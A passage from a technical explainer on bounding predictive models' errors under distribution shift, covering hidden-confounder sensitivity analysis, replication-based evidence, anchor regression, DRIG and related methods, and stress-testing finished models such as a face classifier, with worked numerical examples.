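where the noise in the treatment also has variance 1. The treatment has no effect, but a regression of the outcome on the treatment and M gives both of them a coefficient of 0.5. Among people with the same treatment, those with a high M tend to have a low H, which hides half of M's true coefficient of 1. An analyst who assumes that H also has a coefficient of 0.5 will remove only half of the false effect. The formal procedure that Cinelli and Hazlett propose avoids this error. The analyst states how strong the hidden cause could be as a multiple of a measured one, and the procedure returns a bound on its strength that allows for the distortion.

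The bound is still hard to interpret in practice because, as *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) points out, it concerns only the part of the hidden cause that the recorded variables don't already predict. If the hidden cause is access to care and the records contain income and age, the analyst has to judge how much access varies among people of the same income and age. Experts are unlikely to have strong intuitions about that.

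Other versions rely less on picking a single good comparison. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* proposes leaving out each possible set of d measured variables and averaging the resulting confounding. An analyst can then report how much hidden confounding a conclusion would survive, counted in typical measured variables. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) applies benchmarking to the use of trial results in a new population, which is closer to the problem of dataset shift. A hidden variable matters in that setting only if it changes the treatment's effect and differs between the trial and the new population, so the method multiplies the two strengths. In the paper's example, age was the strongest measured variable, with a product of 0.02. If overturning the result takes a larger product, a hidden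 variable would have to be stronger than age to do it.

Benchmarking assumes that the researchers measured the important variables. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that it can't rule out omitted confounders. In the Puerto Rico example, the important variable was ability to speak English, and a benchmark based on the other variables could easily have been too low.

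Few researchers have adopted any of these methods, at least in political science. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at the 2017 issues of three leading journals and found 64 papers that clearly described a strategy other than a randomised experiment for identifying causal effects. Only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Does the measured shift predict the hidden one?

Benchmarking mostly concerns how strongly a hidden cause acts. A developer setting a bound for a robustness set also has to know how much the cause shifts from one place to another. Replication projects offer evidence on this because they repeat the same experiment on different groups of people.

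Measured differences between the groups may explain most of the differences in results, leaving little for hidden causes. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, tested this on three pairs of studies. They reweighted the participants in each replication to match those in the original study, and checked how much of the gap between the two results disappeared.

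The clearest case was an experiment on false memories. Dutch students who moved their eyes from side to side while recalling a video of a car crash answered, on average, 1.14 fewer of 15 questions correctly than a control group. In a Californian replication, the difference was only 0.09. The replicators suspected that depression explained the discrepancy between the studies, since 13% of their students had moderate or severe depression scores and none of the Dutch students did. But matching the two samples on depression, age, sex and the vividness of the memory barely changed the discrepancy, and chance couldn't explain it either.

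In an experiment on whether a good mood makes people more patient about money, measured differences again explained none of the gap, though chance and publication bias might explain all of it. The third pair, on sharing false headlines about Covid-19, was too noisy to support firm conclusions. Reweighting seemed to halve both the gap for true headlines and the gap for false ones, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

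Adjusting for a measured variable can even increase the gap. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated course exercise that helps mainly students who know calculus. Everyone at the original university has taken calculus, but in the replication mostly older students have. The original students are younger, so matching on age gives more weight to young students in the replication, few of whom know calculus.

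Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, confirmed on a much larger scale that measured differences between sites explain too little, but found another use for them. They used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites from two social science replication projects, the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1. For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they predicted the result at one site from the full data at the other and the characteristics of the first site's participants, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so less often, both when the method ignored shifts and when it adjusted for the measured ones. The adjustment sometimes made coverage worse, because the method then underestimated the remaining uncertainty.

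They next compared the size of the measured shift with the size of the shift left over. For L uncorrelated features, and with f(X) standing for the best prediction of Y at the original site, the two measures are

$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[X_l]-\mathbb{E}[X_l])^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_l)}}\,,\qquad t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y-f(X)]}{\mathrm{sd}(Y-f(X))}\,.$$

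The first is the typical change in a feature's average, in standard deviations. The second is the average error of the old prediction at the new site, also in standard deviations. For experiments, Y is replaced with a quantity whose average is the treatment effect. In the lab-result case, a rise of 1.5 in A moves the average lab result by 1.06 standard deviations and the average error by 0.61.

In both projects, the leftover shift was smaller than the measured shift for most pairs of sites, and it tended to be larger where the measured shift was larger. A simple rule based on this pattern is to assume that the average error, in standard deviations, is no larger than t_X. A developer who sees lab results move by 1.06 would allow for an average error of up to 1.30 in the units of Y. The true value, 0.75, is within that limit.

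Intervals based on this rule reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals that allowed every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence also did, but they were much wider, even though the researchers had chosen the divergence limit using the shifts that actually occurred. When data on other hypotheses from the same sites were available, the researchers could estimate the usual ratio of leftover to measured shift instead of assuming a limit of 1. Coverage stayed close to 95%, and the intervals were almost as short as those based on the true ratios.

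They attribute differences between such sites to many small accidents. They model this by dividing the population into many equally common groups and randomly changing the size of each. The average of every variable, measured or not, then shifts by a similar number of standard deviations. In an experiment, some of the variation in results also comes from random assignment to treatment. Experimenters keep the assignment procedure the same at every site, so the leftover shift tends to be smaller than the measured one.

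A developer of a predictive model can't count on that last step, because an ordinary prediction problem has no randomised treatment. If the features and hidden causes fully determine the outcome, the same formulas imply that the leftover shift is about as large as the measured one and, with many features, larger about a third of the time. To be 95% sure, the developer would then have to allow for roughly twice the measured shift. The evidence also concerns averages and treatment effects, while a worst-case loss depends on squared error. Even where the rule works, its intervals are usually right but don't set a limit that always holds.

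The inference fails most obviously when someone has matched the sites on the measured variables. If two hospitals select patients with the same mix of ages, sexes and incomes, t_X is close to zero by design and gives no information about whether access to care differs. Jin and colleagues say that researchers may then have to return to worst-case analysis with an assumed limit. They also exclude studies in which the sites deliberately use different procedures, because the variables may no longer mean the same thing. For a medical model, a new rule about whom to test could change what the variables mean.

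Deliberately choosing different populations seems to do less harm. The researchers repeated their analysis on 13 survey panels that another team chose for diversity. For most pairs, the measured shift was still larger than the leftover shift. The gap was so large that the intervals were wider than necessary. The researchers suggest that the other team had diversified the panels on characteristics it could observe, which increased the measured shift more than the leftover shift.

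The rule is less reliable when the shift comes from a single large cause. When a government closes clinics or a recession ends people's insurance, access to care can change a great deal within a year, while the patients' age, sex and education stay almost the same. If access also affects the disease by a route that none of the features reflect, the measured shift is near zero but the model's average error can be any size. The random-shift model doesn't describe such changes, which are the main reason to name a hidden cause. For such a cause, a developer could use the measured shift as a minimum for the bound, but would still need an expert to say how much larger the bound should be.

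## What can be promised against kinds of shift absent from the training data?

The methods described so far require the developer to name a hidden cause, then record it or find proxies for it. Data from several environments can take the place of named causes. If two hospitals differ in a way that matters to a model, the difference shows up in the model's errors, even if nobody knows what caused it.

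Anchor regression with hospital labels already works like this, but its penalty depends only on each hospital's average error. In the lab-result case, suppose access to care is unrecorded and has the same average in two hospitals, but Var(A) is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Every model's average error is then zero in both hospitals, so the anchor penalty is zero for every weight. However large λ is, the method returns ordinary least squares on the pooled data, which gives b = 0.714.

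### Learning the directions of shift

Shen and colleagues compare squared errors instead. Their method is called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), and it minimises

$$R_0(b) + (1+\lambda)\sum_e w_e\,\big[R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big].$$

Here R_e(b) is the average squared error in environment e, and the weights w_e add up to 1. Environment 0 is the reference environment, which has the least variation. At λ = 0 the formula is ordinary least squares on the pooled data.

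In the example, the second hospital's error exceeds the first's by 3(1 − b)². With equal weights and λ = 3, the objective is

1 + b² + 7(1 − b)²,

so the best weight is 0.875. The limit on its error is 1.88 for every shift with E[A²] up to 7, where the pooled weight has an error of 2.08. A developer could also just minimise the larger of the two hospitals' errors. That gives b = 0.8, and the guarantee stops at E[A²] = 4, because this approach can't extend beyond the most extreme hospital in the training data.

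The proof resembles the one for anchor regression. In a linear model, the prediction error is a weighted sum cᵀε, where ε now contains the hidden causes as well as the noise. If S_e is the second moment of ε in environment e, then R_e(b) = cᵀS_e c. The objective is therefore the largest error over all replacements v of ε with

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + (1+\lambda)\sum_e w_e\,(S_e-S_0).$$

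Because v replaces everything in ε, the shift can act on the features, the outcome or hidden variables. It can also be the less precise lab machine that broke the guarantee in the first example, if some training hospital had such a machine. If we add a third hospital with Var(A) = 1 and a lab noise variance of 3, and weight all three equally, the guarantee at λ = 3 covers E[A²] up to 5 and, at the same time, a lab noise variance up to 3.67. Unequal access requires a larger weight on the lab result, while a noisy machine requires a smaller one. The best weight is 0.58, and the limit rises to 3.12.

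DRIG's robustness set always contains that of anchor regression with the same λ, and the two coincide if the environments differ only in their means. DRIG requires that the coefficients of the linear equations stay the same everywhere and that the reference environment vary no more than any other environment in any direction. The developer can check the second condition in the data, and Shen and colleagues have a version with a weaker condition. The environments supply only the directions of the shift, so the developer still has to choose λ.

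### Equal gradients and hidden confounding

Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, derive a related penalty for models of any form, including neural networks. When a hidden cause affects both X and Y, they look for a model whose error has the same gradient (the rate at which the error changes with the weights) in every environment. A popular alternative is to look for one model that is best in every environment, which requires the gradient to be zero in each. No weight achieves this in the two-hospital example, since the best weights are 0.5 and 0.8, but at b = 1 the gradient is 2 in both hospitals. The paper's objective is the average error plus λ times the variance of the gradient across environments.

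The guarantee covers mixtures of the training environments in which some weights may be negative, but all must add up to 1 and none may be below −η. With two hospitals and η = 1, the most extreme mixture is twice the second hospital minus the first. In the example, this mixture has E[A²] = 2 · 4 − 1 = 7, the same reach as DRIG with λ = 3. The shift may act on the features, the outcome or a hidden variable, but it must extend a difference that exists between training environments.

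Their theorem gives a loose upper limit on the error for all such mixtures. The limit is the average training error plus two terms. The first grows with the largest gap in gradients, and the second with how much the average of Y² differs between environments. That average is 2 in the first hospital and 5 in the second, so the second term is 4.5 at η = 1. For b = 1, the limit is therefore at least 6.5, although the true error is 2.00 after any change in access. The theorem is more useful as a motivation for the penalty than as a source of numerical limits.

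Bellot and van der Schaar also state that equal gradients keep the error on every mixture at or below the training average. This fails if one hospital simply has noisier outcomes, because the gradients then agree at every weight but the error keeps growing as the mixture moves further towards the noisy hospital.

They tested the method on chest X-rays from two sources. In the two training sets, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases came from one source, but in the test set only 10% did. Standard training reached 52.7% accuracy on the test set, barely better than guessing. Their method reached 63.1%, and the best of the four competing methods reached 58.6%. In a second test, they predicted survival after heart failure and deleted the patients' ages, which made age a hidden cause. On a study left out of training, their method reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for standard training. On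 voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease, it did about as well as the best competing method.

### Dropping the causal model

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* needs neither a reference environment nor linear causal equations. Its method computes how the second moments of X and Y differ between two environments. The first environment may vary more in some directions and the second in others, so the method adjusts the difference to count both kinds as directions in which a future environment might vary more. The robustness set contains every distribution whose second moments are at most the average of those in the two environments plus λ/2 times the adjusted difference. The worst-case loss over this set again has an exact formula.

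For the first pair of hospitals, the result is the same as DRIG's. But consider a different pair, one with unequal access (E[A²] = 4) and one with the imprecise machine (lab noise variance 3). The difference between their errors is

3(1 − b)² − 2b² = b² − 6b + 3.

The method replaces this with a penalty that is zero where the difference is flat, here (b − 3)². As λ grows, the weight therefore approaches 3, although the best weights for the two hospitals are 0.8 and 0.25. At λ = 3 the weight is 1.17, and the errors in the two hospitals are 2.47 and 5.11, compared with 2.10 and 2.12 for pooled least squares.

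The theorem still holds, but the second hospital lies outside the robustness set for every λ, even though it is in the training data. Cross-validation wouldn't help, because the method picks the λ with the smallest penalty on held-out data, and with plenty of data that is the largest λ available. Building a set from moments alone gives no reason to expect the next environment to fall inside it. DRIG needs a reference environment, and neither hospital qualifies, so the developer would at least have had a warning.

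The paper tests the method on human cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and 1,120 cells in which one of four feature genes was suppressed, and the test covered 417 other suppressed genes. Ordinary least squares was more accurate than the method for 75% of them, mostly by small margins. With only 100 cells from each training environment, it was more accurate for only 23%. But cross-validation chose λ = 0.28 in that case, which hardly extends the robustness set, so the gain may come more from steadier estimates than from protection against shifts. In the full-sample test, 198 of the 417 environments fell roughly within the robustness set, and the guarantee didn't apply to the other 219.

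### Synthetic environments from one dataset

A developer with a single dataset has no environments to compare. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) create artificial ones by reweighting the data. They assume that Y equals a function of its causes plus noise, and that the noise is independent of the function's value. That function's average squared error is then the same for patients with low predictions as for those with high ones.

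Other models may lack this property. Suppose a model's average squared error is 1 in the half of patients with lower predictions and 3 in the other half. Its overall error is 2, but in a population where 80% of patients resemble the second half, its error would be 2.6. The method ranks patients by prediction and, at every cutoff, compares the squared error below the cutoff with what an even spread would give. It averages the squares of these differences to get a penalty, then adds λ times the penalty to the ordinary error.

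This objective also corresponds to a worst case, but the set of possible shifts has no fixed boundary. Instead, larger changes in the mix of patients are penalized more. Suppose the new population gives patients weights that rise evenly from 0.5 for the lowest prediction to 1.5 for the highest. By the theorem, the error is then at most the objective plus 1/(4λ), which is 0.05 at λ = 5.

The guarantee covers only changes in how common each level of prediction is, with P(Y | X) fixed. This is a narrow kind of covariate shift that excludes changes in access to care. If the variables in the lab-result case are Gaussian, ordinary least squares already has the same error at every level of prediction, so the penalty at its weight, b = 0.5, is zero and the method returns that weight for every λ.

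When the data aren't Gaussian, the method can do more than the theorem guarantees, because under further conditions a large λ recovers the causal function. Yang and colleagues simulated an outcome with one cause and one effect among the features, then changed how the outcome produced the effect. The error of least squares rose from 2.86 to between 8.93 and 13.86, while the error of their method stayed at about 4.0. Recovering the causal function requires, among other conditions, that no model with an even error makes predictions correlated with the noise in Y, and a single dataset can't show whether this is true.

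They also combined the penalty with DRIG and tested it on the same kind of cells. In each of the 50 test environments, a different gene outside the model's ten was suppressed, so each shift came from a hidden variable. The table shows the largest error over the 50 environments, averaged over 20 random draws of training data.

| Training environments with a suppressed gene | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG and synthetic |
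|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | – | – | 0.74 | – |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The synthetic environments help most when real ones are scarce, and DRIG does better once there are enough real ones. But these results overstate how well the robust methods perform, because the researchers chose each method's settings using the test errors and picked the 50 genes for which least squares on untreated cells did worst. With no real environments, the best λ was always the largest one they tried, so it's unclear how a developer would choose it in practice.

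### Directions that never varied in training

Both DRIG and the method of Bellot and van der Schaar can protect against larger versions of the differences seen between training environments, but not against a kind of difference that none of those environments showed. For example, if a drug's dose is a feature in the model and every training hospital follows the same dosing guideline, neither method protects against a move to a hospital that follows a different one.

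Let X be the dose and Y the severity of the disease, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and let their covariance be 0.5. The structural equation is

Y = βX + noise,

where β is the effect of the dose. The noise may be correlated with X, because doctors give higher doses to patients who seem to need them. If β is 0.5, the drug's effect accounts for the whole covariance. If β is −1, the drug makes people better, and sicker patients getting higher doses contributes 1.5 to the covariance. Both models fit the training data perfectly, and so does a model with any other β.

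Now the new hospital changes its doses by an amount A that is unrelated to need, with E[A²] = 4. For a predictor with weight b, the average squared error becomes

(1 − b + b²) + 4(β − b)².

The part in the first brackets is the training error, which is the same in all these models. The second part depends on β, which the training data don't determine.

| True effect β | Error with b = 0.5 | Error with b = 0 |
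|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.75 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 5.00 |

So the worst-case loss is itself unknown, although the developer has stated exactly how far the dose may shift. As with the single noisy proxy, the answer of *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (by Kostin, Gnecco and Yang) is a second worst case, over the causal models:

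$$\sup_{\text{models that fit the training data}}\ \ \sup_{\text{allowed shifts}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big].$$

The researchers work this out for linear models in which the shift acts on the features only. In the example, let τ be the strength of the unseen shift, meaning the largest allowed E[A²], and suppose that β lies between −K and K. The unknown part of the error is τ(β − b)². It is largest when β has the opposite sign to b and is as far from zero as possible, at which point β and b differ by K + |b|. The extra penalty is therefore

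τ(K + |b|)².

With τ = 4 and K = 1, a weight of 0.5 adds 4 · 1.5² = 9 to its training error of 0.75, and a weight of 0 adds 4 to its training error of 1. These sums are the largest values in their columns of the table.

With several features, some directions will have varied in training and others not. The full objective is

$$R_0(b) + (1+\lambda)\,(\beta_S-b)^\top M\,(\beta_S-b) + \tau\,\big(K+\lVert b_{\text{new}}\rVert\big)^2 .$$

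Here β_S is the part of the effect that the training shifts identify, M describes the size and direction of those shifts, and b_new is the part of the weights that lies along the new directions. The third term is new. DRIG and anchor regression minimise the first two when the training shifts act only on the features (for anchor regression, only on their means).

### Why the best model ignores them

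When the unseen shift is large, the best b_new is zero. In the dose example, raising the weight slightly from b = 0 reduces the training error at a rate of 1 per unit of weight, because dose and severity are correlated. But the penalty rises at a rate of 2τK, which is 8 when τ = 4 and K = 1, so even a small positive weight increases the sum of the two. With K = 1, the best weight is zero for every τ of 0.5 or more. If τ is only 0.1, the best weight is 0.36, compared with 0.5 under ordinary least squares.

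A negative weight is no better, because the worst β is then positive. The developer doesn't know the sign of the effect, so any nonzero weight on the dose increases the largest possible error.

A model that ignores the dose is still vulnerable to changes in it. If the drug has an effect, changing the dose changes how ill people are, but the model's predictions don't adjust. Once τ reaches 0.5, the smallest achievable worst-case loss is 1 + τ, which grows without limit. The worst-case loss for ordinary least squares is 0.75 + 2.25τ, which grows more than twice as fast. Along directions that did vary in training, by contrast, the best worst-case loss levels off as the shift gets stronger. If the next hospital follows the old guideline after all, leaving out the dose raises the error from 0.75 to 1.00.

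### Where the bound K comes from

No amount of data from the training hospitals can determine K, the limit on the size of the drug's effect β, because a model with β = 100 fits that data as well as one with β = 0.5. Without K, every predictor's worst-case error is infinite. A randomised trial of the drug could provide a value for K, or a pharmacologist could argue for one. If the pharmacologist chooses K = 1 but β is actually −2, the model that ignores the dose has an error of 17 after a shift of strength 4, which exceeds the computed limit of 5.

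In the paper's general version, the developer bounds the length of the whole vector of effects by a number C. The training data then help a little. If C is 1.25 and the identified part of the effects has length 0.75, the rest has length at most

√(1.25² − 0.75²) = 1.

A single bound on length treats all features alike, and its meaning changes if someone records the dose in grams instead of milligrams. A separate bound for each effect would be easier to defend.

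Allowing only shifts in the features is also a serious restriction for hidden causes. A new dosing guideline fits this restriction reasonably well, but access to care in the original lab-result case doesn't, because access also affects the disease in ways that don't go through the lab result.

### The gene-expression experiment

The paper tests the idea on another set of human cells with suppressed genes. The researchers predicted each of 28 always-active genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. For each target, they made three training sets, each with 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which one of the three feature genes was suppressed. Each training set therefore contained a shift in one feature and none in the other two.

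Some test cells were new cells with the same gene suppressed, and the rest had one of the other two genes suppressed. The second group, which represented the unseen shifts, made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test cells. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by testing first on only the cells closest to the untreated average and then adding more distant ones. They compared their predictor with least squares, anchor regression, DRIG and invariant causal prediction, which searches for features with a stable relation to the outcome.

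With no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once a third of the test cells came from unseen shifts, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new predictor did best in the tests with unseen shifts, and its lead grew with their share. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts got stronger. The paper plots these errors, averaged over all targets and training sets, but doesn't list their values.

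Protection against one shift did harm under another, probably because a model that relies less on the feature that shifted in training relies more on the other two, which are the ones that shift in the test. The new predictor's success also depended on the researchers setting K to 1 and λ to 49 by hand, and suppressing a feature gene is close to the kind of shift that their theory describes. Still, for a developer who expects new kinds of shift, anchor regression and DRIG can be worse than doing nothing.

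### Bounds from a causal diagram

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, also bound a predictor's error by the worst case over all causal models that fit, but without assuming linear equations. The developer draws a causal diagram and marks each variable whose mechanism may differ in the new environment. The training data constrain the unmarked mechanisms, and the marked ones may change in any way. The bound is the largest error the predictor could have in the new environment under any model that agrees with the diagram and the data.

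Suppose a disease affects a test result, and only the frequency of the disease may change. In training, the test misses 30% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. A predictor that repeats the test result then has an error rate between 10% and 30% in any new hospital, so the bound is 30%, with no need to specify how far the frequency might move. If the developer also marks the test as something that may change, because the new hospital may use a different one, the bound becomes 100%.

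Hidden common causes are a problem for diagrams that mark which variables may shift. A change in unrecorded access to care alters both the test result and the disease, so both must be marked, and the diagram then rules out no shifts. If the training data record access as a few categories, the developer can mark access alone, and the bound is the error rate in the category where the predictor does worst. A diagram can therefore replace the assumption of linearity, but a guarantee against shifts in an unmeasured cause still needs a limit on their size.

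Computing the bound takes a lot of computation. A yes/no variable with k yes/no causes can respond to them in 2^(2^k) ways, which is 256 for three causes and more than 4 billion for five. A hidden cause shared by several variables multiplies these numbers, because the search must then consider combinations of responses. An exact calculation is practical only for very small diagrams. For larger ones, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network and use gradient descent to search for the model that fits the data and makes the error as large as possible. To train a robust predictor, they have to repeat the search, each time adding the worst environment found to the training problem. If a search stops before it reaches the true maximum, the resulting bound is too low, and the developer has no simple way to tell.

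## How can a finished model be tested against named shifts?

The methods so far all produce a new model. But a hospital often buys a finished model that it can't retrain, and a regulator has to judge models that other people built. Both need to know how badly a model could perform if something specific changed.

In 2022, Thams and colleagues published a way to estimate how much a named shift could harm a model's performance. The evaluator names a mechanism that may change, such as doctors' decisions about whom to test, and limits how far it may move. The method then searches within that limit for the most damaging change. It works for any type of model because all it needs from the model is its loss on each evaluation record.

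### A change in who gets tested

In the laboratory-testing example, half the patients are sick. Doctors order a test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The test result averages 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a variance of 1. The model predicts disease from whether a patient had the test and, if so, the result. It is right for 75% of patients.

The model labels every untested patient healthy, so it is wrong about all the untested patients who are sick. Among tested patients, it is wrong about 7% of the sick and 69% of the healthy. Most tested patients in the training data were sick, so the model predicts "healthy" only when the test result is very low.

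A new testing policy changes the sizes of these four groups but not the error rate within each. If doctors test a share q₁ of sick patients and q₀ of healthy ones, the model's error rate is

½ · [0.07q₁ + (1 − q₁)] + ½ · 0.69q₀.

Thams and colleagues describe the new policy through the log-odds of testing, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The log-odds are −1 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones. After the shift they become

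−1 + δ₀ for healthy patients

1 + δ₀ + δ₁ for sick patients.

So δ₀ makes testing more or less common for everyone, and δ₁ adds a separate change for the sick. Log-odds also put rare and common events on a comparable scale. Adding 0.1 to a probability raises 60% to 70%, but raises 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. The change in log-odds that raises 60% to 70% raises 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.6 in 10,000. Evaluators who find log-odds unintuitive can state the overall testing rate instead, because each δ₀ corresponds to exactly one rate if δ₁ is fixed.

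The limits on δ₀ and δ₁ make a great deal of difference.

| Allowed changes | Worst policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | Doctors test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, with δ₁ = 0 | The overall testing rate falls from 50% to 30% | 69% |

Thams and colleagues imagine an evaluator working down a table like this with medical experts. The experts look at the worst policy, reject it if no hospital would behave that way, and help to tighten the limits. Because they also see the accuracy, they may be tempted to keep tightening the limits until it looks acceptable. It would be safer to agree on the limits before seeing the accuracy.

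An evaluator can also start from an unacceptable accuracy and work out how large a shift would produce it. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's stability as the smallest change in the data that produces a chosen deterioration. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues that such measures are easier to interpret because the evaluator doesn't have to choose the size of the shift in advance. In the laboratory example with δ₁ = 0, accuracy falls to 60% only if doctors cut testing from 50% of patients to about 14%, and no increase in testing lowers it that far.

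The calculation can also show whether to remove a fragile feature. In a version of the example that includes age, a model using only age has the same loss under every testing policy. A model that also uses the test has a lower loss over a wide range of policies and does worse only if testing falls substantially. An evaluator who thinks such a fall is implausible should keep the test.

### The second-order approximation

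The laboratory example is simple enough to have an exact formula. With many shifting parameters and a real model, the evaluator has to estimate the loss from data and search for the shift that maximizes it, which is hard in general. Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the training distribution.

Let δ be a single parameter added to every patient's log-odds of testing. Let ℓ be the loss on a record (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if right), let O be 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a test in training for patients with the same disease status.

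1. *Write the shift as weights.* Adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a test by e^δ. The new population is therefore the old one with each record weighted by w = e^(δO) / E[e^(δO) | Y], and the average loss after the shift is E[wℓ].
2. *Find the slope.* The derivative of w at δ = 0 is O − p. The average loss therefore starts to change at a rate of E[ℓ(O − p)]. This is positive if, among patients with the same disease status, the model tends to do worse on those who had the test.
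3. *Find the curvature.* Differentiating again gives E[ℓ((O − p)² − p(1 − p))].
4. *Put them together.* The approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta\cdot\text{slope} + \tfrac12\,\delta^2\cdot\text{curvature}.$$

Every term is an average over the existing evaluation data. To estimate the slope and curvature, the evaluator fits two auxiliary models that take disease status as input, one to predict the loss and one to predict testing, and then averages products of their residuals.

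For the laboratory model, the approximation is 0.252 − 0.024δ + 0.037δ².

| δ | Overall testing rate | True error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3% | 48.0% | 93.7% |
| −2 | 16% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| −1 | 31% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 1 | 69% | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 30.8% | 35.2% |

The approximation is good for moderate shifts and useless at δ = −4. It does correctly identify less testing as the more dangerous direction.

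With several parameters, the approximate loss is a quadratic function that may have more than one local maximum within the allowed region. If that region is a ball or an ellipsoid, standard algorithms still find the global maximum quickly.

Thams and colleagues also prove a limit on the approximation's error. For one parameter, it is ½δ² times the largest change in curvature as the shift goes from zero to δ. At δ = −2 in the laboratory example, the curvature goes from 0.074 to −0.028, so the limit is 0.20, while the actual error is 0.056. An evaluator can use the theorem to understand when the approximation works well, but it is little help in certifying a particular number, because calculating the limit requires the curvature in populations that nobody has observed.

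For a shift in the average of a numeric feature such as age, the approximation's accuracy depends on how well the model's errors at the original values predict its errors at the shifted values. The approximation is exact if the model is off by the same amount everywhere, but it can be poor if the model's squared error at one age is little help in predicting its squared error at a slightly higher age.

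The approximation is also exact for the linear models of anchor regression when only the average of A shifts. In the lab-result case, if the average of A rises by δ, the error of ordinary least squares is exactly 1.50 + 0.25δ².

### Why reweighting becomes unstable

A more direct method, based on the first step of the derivation, is importance sampling, which weights the records and averages the losses. It works well when the shifting variable is a yes/no decision, such as ordering a test. In simulations by Thams and colleagues, it stayed accurate for large changes in testing, while the quadratic did not.

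Numeric variables are harder. Suppose a Gaussian measurement has mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator wants to test the effect of raising the mean by δ. A record with value x then gets the weight exp(δx − δ²/2). For δ = 3, this is 0.011 for a record at the old mean and 90 for a record at the new one. Only about one record in 740 lies at or above the new mean, so the estimate depends on a handful of records.

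The variance of the reweighted estimate grows roughly like e^(δ²), while the variance of the quadratic grows like δ⁴. Thams and colleagues illustrate this with a "loss" equal to x itself, whose true average after the shift is δ. For δ = 3 and 10,000 records, their formulas give a standard error of 5.5 for reweighting and 0.19 for the quadratic. This example favours the quadratic because the average is linear in δ, so the approximation has no bias.

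Searching for the worst shift makes the problem more serious, because an optimiser that maximises a noisy estimate tends to choose shifts where the estimate happens to be too high.

### Thirty-one ways to shift a face classifier

Thams and colleagues tested both methods on a neural network that classifies gender from pictures of faces. They used artificial faces, made by a generator trained on celebrity photographs, so they could create new images from any shifted population and measure the network's true accuracy on them.

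Eight attributes, including age, baldness, glasses and lipstick, could change in frequency. Each had one parameter for every combination of its causes, so baldness had four, for young and old men and women. The researchers limited the square root of the sum of the squares of all 31 parameters to 2. The largest allowed shift moves each log-odds by only 0.36 if it is spread evenly, but could move a probability from 27% to 73% if it is all in one parameter.

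They repeated the search on 100 evaluation sets of 1,000 images each. The classifier's accuracy was 91.2% before any shift and averaged 87.4% under the shifts the quadratic search found. Reweighting found milder shifts, under which accuracy averaged 88.9%. The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

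In one typical worst case, the share of older women who are bald rose from 5% to 11%, and the share of young men who are bald fell from 38% to 21%. This suggests that the classifier uses baldness as a cue for gender. None of 400 random shifts of the same length lowered accuracy as much.

A fall of less than four points is mild, but the falls were much larger at wider bounds.

| Limit on length | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate of the same shift | Reweighting search: true accuracy | Its own estimate |
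|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The most reliable procedure used the quadratic to find the shift and reweighting to estimate its effect. Its estimates were within about two points of the truth at every limit on the shift. Using reweighting for both steps greatly exaggerated the damage.

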